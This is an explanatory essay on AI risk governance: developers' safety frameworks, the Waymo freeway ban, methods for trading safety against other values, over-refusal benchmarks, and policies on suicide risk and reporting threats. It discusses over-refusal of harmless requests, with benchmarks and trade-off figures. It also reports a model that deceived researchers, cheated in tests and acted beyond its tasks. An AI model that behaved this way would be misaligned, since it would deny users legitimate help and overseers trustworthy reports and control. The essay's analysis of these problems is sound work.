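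The company describes the safeguards that each tier requires, then determines whether the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place, so reaching a tier doesn't by itself make the risk unacceptable. The company must include a *safety margin* for possible errors, such as tests that may have missed some of what the model can do or safeguards that attackers may get around. This is like judging the chatbot on 17 missed emergencies instead of ten. The code also refers to the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data don't yet allow a full assessment.

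If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and assess the risk again. It must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for each release, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards setting the criteria in advance as the main protection, because a company then can't relax them just before a release. This helps, but a company can still set lenient criteria early. The code also lets companies express their estimates as a risk matrix, even one that uses only words such as "unlikely" and "high", so the faults of matrices can affect decisions about the most powerful models.

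### Two developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's public summary of how it meets the EU code and a Californian law. It covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of human control over a model each have three tiers.

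In the weapons tiers, for example, a tier 1 model offers little more than public information or gives minor help to experts. A tier 2 model gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. A tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of creating a known biological threat without human help. For tier 2, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year avoids a common problem with comparisons, where each new model looks safe because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

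Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, uses *critical capability levels* for the threats that need the strictest controls. In April 2026 the company added *tracked capability levels* in some areas, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an updated post. The company assesses the "inherent" risk, mitigates it, assesses the residual risk, and then decides whether to accept it. Recording the risk both before and after mitigation is useful because an auditor who knew only that the chatbot missed ten emergencies would not realise that it might miss 50 if the warning-sign questions stopped working.

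OpenAI's document is more explicit about uncertainty. The company treats the result of a single round of capability tests as the minimum the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. As a precaution, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.

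The two frameworks are most alike in leaving the final decision to people inside the company. OpenAI describes how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and its tiers include no figure for acceptable residual risk. A commentary on the other framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Some judgement is unavoidable because test results can conflict, but outsiders can't easily check a decision when the only rule is that the company must consider all the available evidence.

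OpenAI's public document also has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. The company calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release. The code requires measurable tiers for this risk. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more than the public summary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a larger role to published risk reports and includes a procedure for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier 2026 version of the policy, found such reports valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on what the company says about itself.

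Competition can also change how much risk a developer accepts. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The argument is that one more such model adds little danger. But this rule makes the worst competitor the standard, so if every company adopted it, the first careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

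None of this would protect the chatbot's users. Its ten missed emergencies happen in ten separate conversations, so they would never amount to 50 deaths in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a companion document from 2025, sets an even higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A language model could fully satisfy its developer's framework and still be unsafe for giving medical advice, so the chatbot needs its own limit.

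### Waymo and the California freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, judges its safety mainly by comparing its cars with human drivers. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents of this kind and a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic.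 Waymo said nobody was hurt.

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the California DMV said Waymo's cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply.

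The decision implied a fixed limit under which a driverless car must not repeatedly enter closed work zones, however rarely it crashes elsewhere. It was also precautionary, because the department acted on a hazard before anyone was injured and left Waymo to prove that the cars were safe.

Waymo's figure doesn't show that the department was wrong, because an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence about freeway work zones, which make up a tiny part of that distance. A software fault can also recur in every car until engineers correct it, and a crash into a road crew at freeway speed could kill several people. The best argument against the ban is that some passengers will instead ride with human drivers, who may crash more often. To judge that argument, the department would need injury rates for freeways alone, including work zones. Restricting the cars on freeways but not on city streets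 was a reasonable response to the evidence, since it addressed the hazard and kept most of the benefit.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

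OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra implied a fixed limit on risk, which the model's benefits could not justify exceeding. People expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but that ability makes deception more dangerous because nobody is watching each step. Comparing it with competitors' models might have led to a different decision, since some models already on the market cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs. ALARP would have supported the cancellation, because OpenAI lost relatively little by waiting for a better model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

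The bar itself is harder to identify, because the loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's framework describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, and don't limit how often it may deceive people in tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the framework how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether its successor had to meet the same standard. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is good independent evidence about that model, but without a published limit, the result can't show that OpenAI applied the same rule to both.

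## Methods for weighing safety against other principles

Even with a limit on missed emergencies, the company still has to decide how much else to give up to meet it. The warning-sign questions cut the symptom chatbot's missed emergencies from 50 a month to ten, and the example has so far assumed that they have almost no downside. Suppose they make the chatbot more cautious with everyone. Of the 99,000 people who have no emergency, it needlessly sends 4% to hospital without the questions and 12% with them. Needless visits rise from 3,960 a month to 11,880, an increase of 7,920. Because the questions prevent 40 missed emergencies a month, there are 198 extra needless visits for each one prevented.

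Neither version of the chatbot passes the audit. The version without the questions catches only 95% of emergencies, below the required 99%, and the version with them exceeds the 5% limit on needless referrals. Someone has to decide which criterion to relax, or find a better design.

The figure of 198 is the right one for deciding whether to keep the questions, because it measures what they add. The company might prefer to quote the chatbot's overall ratio with the questions, which sounds much better at 12 needless referrals for each correct one (11,880 against 990). But the chatbot would have made 950 of those 990 correct referrals without the questions.

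### Five methods

*Strict ranking* puts safety first and uses other principles only to choose between equally safe options. An auditor who ranked this way would keep the questions whether they led to 198 or 2,000 extra visits for each missed emergency they prevented. The usual objection is that even the smallest gain in safety would then outweigh any loss of privacy, freedom or usefulness. A defender can reply that the ranking should cover only grave harms above a certain probability, but choosing that probability requires weighing safety against other things.

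Ranking principles also fails when both options put safety at risk. If one missed emergency in ten ends in death, the questions prevent four deaths a month. But if the longer queues cause more than one death for every 1,980 extra visits, the questions cause more deaths than they prevent, and putting safety first would mean removing them. There is also no agreed order of principles to adopt. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, found that public bodies, experts and private companies prioritize different principles.

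In *balancing*, the method of Ross and of Beauchamp and Childress, the auditor judges which prima facie duty is weightier in the case at hand. One way is to put a dollar value on both sides. If a needless visit costs the patient and the hospital $1,000 in total, the questions cost $7.92 million a month, or about $2 million for each death prevented. American agencies commonly accept $10 million per death prevented, so by that standard the questions are worthwhile unless a visit costs more than about $5,000.

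Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, accept such calculations as part of a decision but warn that numbers often hide value judgements. This calculation assumes that enough wasted afternoons can add up to a death, which some people would deny. It also ignores who is harmed and who benefits. Whittlestone and colleagues cite an earlier objection by the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert that a principle such as justice doesn't tell anyone what is just, so careful auditors can reach opposite answers.

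The best reply is that balancing can at least be consistent. An auditor who accepts 198 visits per emergency here but rejects a different safeguard that requires only 50 has to explain the difference. Consistency doesn't prove that 198 is acceptable, but it makes it harder for auditors to adjust the standard to suit a client.

*Specification* narrows a principle until it no longer conflicts with another. The company might replace "avoid missed emergencies" with "when symptoms could mean death or permanent damage within hours, send the user to hospital if in doubt". It would then keep only the questions about chest pain, breathing and signs of stroke. Suppose these questions catch 32 of the 40 emergencies but cause only 960 of the extra visits, or 30 per emergency. The other questions catch the remaining eight emergencies but cause 870 extra visits for each one, a difference that can't be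 seen in the overall average of 198.

With the narrower rule, the chatbot would meet the 5% limit on needless referrals but miss 18 emergencies a month, so it would still fail the 99% criterion unless someone rewrote that too. Critics can fairly say that specification moves the conflict into the drafting of the rule, where fewer people will notice it. But a rule that the company publishes in advance applies to every user alike, and outsiders can challenge its wording. Narrow rules are also limited in use. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of companies' pledges not to develop autonomous weapons, which are specific enough to hold the companies to but apply to one sector and have many opponents.

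*Proportionality* is a four-step test from law. A measure that burdens people must (1) serve a legitimate aim, (2) help to achieve it, (3) be no more burdensome than any alternative that works as well, and (4) not impose a burden that is excessive for the aim. The warning-sign questions pass the first two steps but may fail the third. If a nurse could phone flagged users within minutes and safely tell most of them to stay home, most of the 7,920 visits would be unnecessary. The auditor could then reject the questions in their present form without deciding whether 198 is too many.

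Sceptics regard the last step as balancing under another name. They are right about that step, but the earlier steps have already removed the options that impose pointless burdens. A more practical problem is that the test doesn't specify whether a much more expensive alternative counts as available. A company that couldn't afford the nurses would claim that the questions were the least burdensome measure available to it.

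*Constraints* are rules that no benefit can justify breaking. For example, the chatbot may not exaggerate danger to frighten people into going to hospital, and the company may not secretly sell users' symptoms to pay for nurses. An absolute rule may forbid something plainly worthwhile. Whittlestone and colleagues cite a British parliamentary committee that considered it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. That rule would exclude a diagnostic system that was more accurate than doctors but couldn't explain its decisions, even if patients wanted to use it.

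Supporters of constraints can avoid most such cases by keeping the list short and limiting it to conduct that a company can always avoid. For example, a company can always avoid deceiving its users, but it can't guarantee that it will never miss an emergency. These constraints don't determine whether 198 visits are too many, because the chatbot can satisfy them with or without the questions.

The methods work better together. An auditor can use constraints to exclude some designs and proportionality to exclude needlessly burdensome ones, then specify the rule for the cases that remain. Any remaining conflict still requires balancing, but by then the auditor is comparing a few reasonable designs.

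### What the EU and UNESCO texts require

*Consider tensions and absolute rights* reproduces a paragraph from the European expert group's 2019 guidelines that uses several of these methods. The group found "no fixed solution" to conflicts between its principles and called for "methods of accountable deliberation". Its example was predictive policing, which may prevent crime but involves surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy. The group expected developers to rely on reasons and evidence instead of intuition, though it didn't expect them to find the right answer from the principles alone.

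Under the same paragraph, some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against anything else, and some situations may have no acceptable trade-off. Where balancing is allowed, a system's overall benefits should "substantially exceed the foreseeable individual risks". This resembles Ross's view that a benefit must be much larger than a harm to justify that harm.

As worded, however, this test is weak because it compares a benefit to the whole population with a risk to one person. Preventing 40 missed emergencies a month looks large beside one user's additional 8% chance of a wasted trip, and almost any widely used system would pass. An auditor could make the test more demanding by adding up the risks across everyone who bears them, as in the figure of 7,920 visits.

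In paragraph 11 of its Recommendation, UNESCO recognises that its values and principles are all desirable in themselves but can conflict in practice. Each conflict must be assessed in context, taking account of proportionality. Any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. UNESCO expects that resolving these conflicts will usually require an impact assessment and discussion with a broad range of affected people. It applies the same approach to transparency, which may have to give way in part to privacy, safety or security.

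Under paragraph 11, the chatbot company would consult hospitals and patients about the extra visits before keeping the questions. The paragraph doesn't give them a ratio to aim for or specify what should happen if they disagree.

In practice, the company usually decides how to weigh safety against other principles. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), which examines the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, argues that organisations should be free to make justifiable ethical trade-offs within the law. It supports the proposal's requirement for technical documentation because this would reveal hidden design choices. It also recommends that regulators give guidance on common conflicts, such as accuracy against privacy, and that organisations publish their trade-offs, since most providers of high-risk systems would check their own work. A hospital could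 then learn that the company had accepted 198 extra visits per emergency, and prepare for them or object.

### PRAISE

Porter, Habli and colleagues propose a fuller procedure, PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance"), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. It extends the *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Britain's offshore industry adopted such cases for safety after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. An assurance case divides one main claim into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

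The main claim in PRAISE is that using the system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. People may still object for selfish or mistaken reasons. Three arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy feed into a fourth about justice. Transparency supports these arguments, because people need information about the system and its developers' decisions to judge them.

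The non-maleficence argument begins with a list of the groups that bear risk. For each group, the developers identify every hazard and its type, such as physical or psychological. They establish each hazard's likelihood with evidence, determine its severity, and show that someone will keep monitoring it while the system is in use. They then list the remaining risks in a table.

The benefit argument works in much the same way, but uses the size of a benefit instead of severity. The developers must show that each benefit is real or can realistically be expected, so that they don't weigh actual risks against imaginary gains. The autonomy argument covers manipulation, deception, consent and people's ability to stop the system. It also covers whether the system responds to what matters to the people it affects. For example, a woman travelling alone at night might not want a driverless taxi to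 pick up a group of drunk men.

For the chatbot's warning-sign questions, the three tables might together look like this:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with an emergency | 40 fewer wrongly told to wait each month | Ten still wrongly told to wait | Little time to question the advice |
| Users with a minor illness | Greater confidence when told to wait | 7,920 more needless visits | Fear makes it harder to decline |
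| Other hospital patients | None | Longer waits, some of them dangerous | No opportunity to consent |
| The company | Better reputation | Complaints about wasted visits | None |

The justice argument then has three steps. In the first, the developers remove unacceptable combinations of roles:

- No group may bear only risk.
- No group that bears risk for minimal benefit may go without compensation.
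- Nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly restricted.

Porter and colleagues assume that developers should not deploy a system if they can't meet these conditions by changing it or its surroundings. The warning-sign questions fail the conditions because other hospital patients wait longer and gain nothing. The company could respond by paying for more triage nurses at the hospital. This step doesn't use the ratio of 198 to one, so the questions would fail even if they led to only two visits per emergency.

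The rule protects people whose losses would be hidden in an overall total, but its result depends on how the developers define the groups. If they replaced "other hospital patients" with "people in the region", nearly everyone would be a potential user, and the group would no longer bear only risk. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the non-maleficence argument, where Porter and colleagues accept that overriding benefits can sometimes justify a risk. In the justice argument, even a large benefit to others can't justify a system that gives one group a small risk and no benefit. The rule would be more practical if it applied only to risks above a minimum size.

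In the second step, the developers check that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. In the third, specialists from several fields deliberate with the affected groups, or with representatives those groups trust. They study the tables and move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts. They propose changes until everyone can accept the result without an unpalatable compromise. The philosopher John Rawls developed this method, called *reflective equilibrium*, to work out principles of justice.

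Powerful participants could refuse any arrangement that didn't favour them. To prevent this, Rawls asked people to reason as if they didn't know their own place in society. Porter and colleagues think that is too much to expect of a real meeting. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they want participants to look for an outcome they could justify to everyone else. They recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on that aim.

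Their example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within a five-mile-wide area. Passengers gain convenience and perhaps lower fares, pedestrians may gain safer streets, and residents may gain cleaner air. The risks include collisions, anxiety, cameras that record passers-by, and software that recognises some pedestrians less reliably than others. Taxi drivers may lose their jobs and get nothing in return, so the first step requires a benefit or meaningful compensation for them. In the second step, the developers might find that disabled people can't use the taxis or that poorer residents must travel further to find affordable transport.

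The deliberation could end in approval on several conditions:

- The council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if quality falls below an agreed level.
- The streets are altered to protect vulnerable pedestrians.
- The developers and the operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Residents have a further say on whether the service is changing their daily behaviour.
- The drivers receive retraining or other work.

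These conditions have an advantage over a single ratio because participants can change the arrangement as well as vote on it. But the example is invented, and everyone in it eventually agrees. In a real dispute, someone would have to decide whether a taxi driver who rejected the retraining offer was being unreasonable.

Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy, discrimination or economic exclusion, or how much of each is tolerable. Many benefits are equally hard to measure, and there may be no record of how people fared before the system arrived. The chatbot's developers, for example, could count needless visits but might have no good way to record the fear that preceded them. Porter and colleagues suggest stating such uncertainty openly in the tables, but participants may still give more weight to the harms that have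 numbers.

PRAISE also leaves its scope open. The developers could consider the people who mined the metals for a taxi's electronics, or those who will live with the service's environmental effects decades later. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable but can leave out serious harm. PRAISE is a good way to organise a disagreement about safety, but it still needs testing on real cases to show whether people can complete it and whether it leads to better decisions.

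### Tensions and Z-Inspection

Whittlestone and colleagues think AI ethics should spend less effort on agreeing on principles and more on studying the tensions between them. They distinguish a strict trade-off, where more of one value always means less of another, from a conflict that exists only because of current technology or social arrangements. A strict trade-off requires a political choice made with extensive public involvement. If better methods could serve both values, people can invest in research or delay the technology until those methods exist.

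The chatbot's conflict looks strict only if the design stays fixed, because better questions or a nurse's phone call might catch the same 40 emergencies with far fewer needless visits. An auditor who followed Whittlestone and colleagues would therefore treat 198 as a measure of the present design and ask what it would take to improve that design. The company still has to choose a version for this month, which involves a trade-off even if a better design arrives next year. Whittlestone and colleagues recognise this and describe the decision whether to wait as a separate tension between short-term and long-term interests. Their approach identifies the disagreement well but doesn't provide a rule for resolving it.

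Z-Inspection turns the search for tensions into an audit procedure. Zicari, Amann and colleagues (2022), in *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice*, describe it as a process for use at any stage of a system's life. It has three phases:

1. *Set up.* The organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team from several fields and decide what the assessment will cover.
2. *Assess.* The team works through scenarios of how people use the system and describes possible problems in its own words. It then matches them to the European group's four principles and seven requirements, and checks the developers' claims against evidence.
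3. *Resolve.* The team makes recommendations and, where necessary, arranges continued monitoring.

Specialists who first describe problems in their own words are less likely to notice only those that already have a label. PRAISE gives developers more structure for reaching a decision, including conditions that can stop a deployment, whereas Z-Inspection is better suited to finding conflicts that nobody has listed.

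Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues applied the process to software that Copenhagen's emergency phone line began using in autumn 2020 (*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, 2021). The software monitors calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of a cardiac arrest. Without the software, dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about ten percentage points.

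The developers had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cardiac arrests, because they considered a missed case much more harmful. They also limited false alarms by making the software ignore background noise, since a passing bus or a dragged chair could sound like gasping, which can be a strong sign of cardiac arrest. The assessment team agreed that there was a trade-off but "could not find a justification" for the balance the developers chose. The developers were therefore in the same position as a chatbot company that chose 198 visits per emergency without recording why.

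The team also found a conflict between saving lives and human control. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, although the software detected more cardiac arrests than they did. The team reasoned that requiring dispatchers to obey the alerts would probably save more people. That argument is incomplete, because fewer than one in five alerts in a clinical trial concerned a real cardiac arrest. Obeying every alert would also lead to more needless resuscitation, which can break ribs if prolonged, and leave fewer ambulances for other patients.

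The software also raised a question of fairness because it missed more cases when callers spoke a language other than Danish or had a heavy dialect.

Some of the assessment's authors worked for the emergency service, including the leader of the project that introduced the software. The team excluded the company that built the software to avoid a conflict of interest, so it could not examine how the software worked, but it did reproduce the trial's results from anonymous data. The 2021 article reports initial findings, which show that the process can uncover tensions but not that it resolves them. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) credits Z-Inspection with better design and greater trust, but it cites work by Zicari's own group as evidence. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes using the process earlier, during the design of a tool to predict type 2 diabetes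 from genetic data. A team that finds a bad trade-off at that stage can still change it easily.

The most useful finding for the chatbot comes from the Copenhagen trial of 5,242 calls, in which dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Zicari and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may have led dispatchers to ignore the software, though they had not yet tested this or other explanations, such as the design of the alert.

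The same could happen to the chatbot's users. The warning-sign questions lower the share of people sent to hospital who have an emergency from about one in five to one in 13. The figure of 198 assumes that everyone keeps following the advice. If just over 4% of people with emergencies stopped believing it, fewer than 950 of the 990 would go to hospital, and the questions would make things worse.

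## How conflicts with other principles are settled in practice

Developers settle most of these conflicts through product decisions, such as which requests a model refuses, when it alerts someone outside the conversation, and what the company publishes. Sometimes they explain their reasons, but sometimes the choice is built into a default setting or a scoring formula, where hardly anyone notices it.

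### Safety against usefulness

*Over-refusal* is a model's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A chatbot that never discusses poisons can't help a poisoner, but it also turns away a father whose toddler has just swallowed bleach. In the symptom chatbot, over-refusal would be a safety failure as well as an inconvenience, since the father could lose critical time.

Auditors measure over-refusal with pairs of prompts that look alike but differ in intent. *XSTest* (2023), an early set, matches safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites one example, a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Auditors then report both the share of harmless prompts the model refuses and the share of harmful prompts it answers. Either rate alone would be misleading, because a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything or nothing.

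XSTest's prompts are short, simple questions in English, each sent as a single message. XSTest reports that tiny changes in wording could turn a refusal into an answer. It recommends the prompts mainly for finding weaknesses, because a model that passes may still refuse other harmless requests. OR-Bench, which followed in 2024, is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. Language models produced the harmless prompts, and AI models also decided which prompts were harmless, so any mistakes in that judgement became part of the test.

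Work from 2026 has concentrated on grading. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) matches harmless and harmful prompts on the same topic and uses two AI models to grade replies to the harmful ones, one checking for unsafe content and the other for refusals. Separate grades are useful because a reply can be neither unsafe nor a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level scale for refusals. At level 1, the model answers directly. At level 2, it may leave out key details, or decline the exact request but offer a useful, safe alternative. At level 5, it also refuses safe related requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation. A simple count of refusals could treat levels 2 and 5 alike, although a user asking about poison would be much better off with a helpline's number than with a lecture.

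*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, used two AI graders from different model families because a single grader may carry biases from its training. It warns that the results depend heavily on the test set, the grader and the setting. Readers can therefore learn very little from a company's advertised 3% over-refusal rate unless the company also names the test.

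The right balance also depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose 1,000 of the symptom chatbot's monthly conversations concern overdoses, poisons or drugs, and 20 of those users intend harm. A strict version refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while a looser version refuses 92% and 4%. Each month, the strict version would refuse about one more harmful request than the looser version, and about 255 more harmless ones. This might be worthwhile if answering the harmful request would give someone a rare and dangerous skill, but not if the answer would only repeat the warning on a medicine packet.

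Developers' published guidelines now favour partial answers in many such cases. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, aims to maximise helpfulness and freedom while limiting harm through sensible defaults. The models should refuse to help plan violence, but they may discuss it for historical, factual or preventive reasons if they leave out operational detail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a harder case in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025). By default, a model should not explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character does so. The company planned to have its models refuse to help teenagers with such a story.

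These rules describe what kind of answer a model should give, but they don't specify how many refusals of harmless requests are acceptable for each harmful answer prevented. An auditor has to ask the company for that figure.

### Users at risk of suicide

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. A company that detects such a conversation can continue it, show a helpline number or tell someone else. Telling someone else might save a life, but it takes away the user's choice of whom to confide in.

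AI developers' policies on suicide risk differ considerably. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, compared six developers as of February 2026. Anthropic used a classifier that triggers a banner with crisis resources. Google's policy was to direct users with high-risk prompts to such resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI combined hotlines with empathy and calming exercises. DeepSeek had no public policy.

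Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation can itself cause harm by abandoning someone in a crisis. A safety plan is a written list, drawn up with the patient's help, of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call, and clinicians don't regard a phone number as one. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found that referrals worked better when a provider connected the patient directly with further care than when the referral was electronic.

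In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an alert that adults can choose to set up, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works as follows:

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
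4. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no part of the conversation.

This design respects autonomy because the user consents in advance and can withdraw at any time. It also protects privacy better than sending a transcript would. But it helps only people who set it up before they need it. NPR reports that someone in crisis may find the setup difficult, and the feature doesn't work until the contact accepts.

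OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect what the person is going through, but its announcement gives no error rate. The rate matters because most conversations don't involve a crisis. Suppose the symptom chatbot had a similar feature for all its users, and 200 of its 100,000 monthly conversations came from people in a suicidal crisis. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise 180 correct alarms and 998 false ones. If reviewers then confirmed 95% of the correct alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, contacts would receive 171 justified alerts and about 100 mistaken ones. Human review would prevent most of the mistaken alerts, but staff would have to read 998 private conversations from people who were not in crisis.

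The strongest argument for intervening is that a user may have told only the chatbot about the danger. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Another argument is that clinicians break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and a company that knows as much as a clinician might seem to have the same duty.

Critics reply that the company usually knows less. Past attempts and self-harm are the best predictors of suicide, and most AI systems have no record of them. Even with a full history, prediction is poor. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every 100 people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear that police will come or that a hospital will hold them against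 their will. If they began to fear the same from chatbots, they might stop mentioning suicide to them at all.

These objections apply much more strongly to sending police than to alerting a friend. If the person would have survived anyway, a friend's visit may still help, but a forced hospital stay could do serious harm. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later Altman announced an exception for teenagers. The company would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was referring self-harm cases to the police in early 2026.

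### Reporting threats to the police

Companies are more willing to call the police when a user threatens someone else. But in June 2025, OpenAI's software detected an account used for conversations about gun violence, and staff reviewed it and banned the user without telling the police. The following February, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, weapon or date. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would report the same account.

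The killings show the harm a high threshold can allow, but neither they nor O'Leary's letter indicates how many harmless people a lower one would expose to investigation. People who write violent fiction or vent their anger can also produce conversations with no target or date.

In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and she was soon arrested on a charge of making written threats. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, point out that some threat laws assume another person received the threat or could see it. It is unclear whether words typed only to an AI qualify. They also argue that preventing an attack and punishing someone for the conversation are separate uses of the same information, so a good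 reason for the first doesn't automatically justify the second.

Cheon and colleagues based their conditions for such reports mainly on American rules about when therapists, healthcare providers and email providers may break confidentiality. Under these conditions, a company should report only serious danger to life or physical safety, have a person review the facts, share no more information than necessary, and publish its criteria in advance. The danger should normally be imminent and the target identifiable, with narrow exceptions when preparations for an attack are evident.

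They then compared these conditions with 27 public documents from six American companies. Only OpenAI limited its reports to imminent danger to people, and only OpenAI stated that humans make the decision. Anthropic's documents also covered serious harm to property and left some decisions to the company's sole discretion. None of the six disclosed which specific facts would trigger a report or whether the user would find out afterwards.

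Three of the study's authors rated the documents, and all three agreed on 41 of 48 judgements. The study covered only published policies, so a company could be more careful in practice than its documents suggest.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a legal duty to report clear threats and an independent panel of experts for difficult cases. The panel would take borderline decisions away from companies, which may fear bad publicity more than they fear a mistaken report. But supporters concede that the law might not have resolved the Tumbler Ridge case, where the threat was not necessarily clear.

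Companies could object that publishing their criteria would teach dangerous users what to avoid. Cheon and colleagues answer that a company can publish the kinds of fact that matter, such as evidence of a weapon, without revealing how its software detects them. It could also publish how many reports it makes and how many prove unfounded, which would not help an attacker.

### Estimating a user's age

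Giving teenagers extra protection requires knowing which users are teenagers. Altman wrote that safety, freedom and privacy conflict here, and that OpenAI puts safety first for teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates a user's age from signals such as the times of day they are active, their patterns of use and the age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for under-18s, which reduce content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm.

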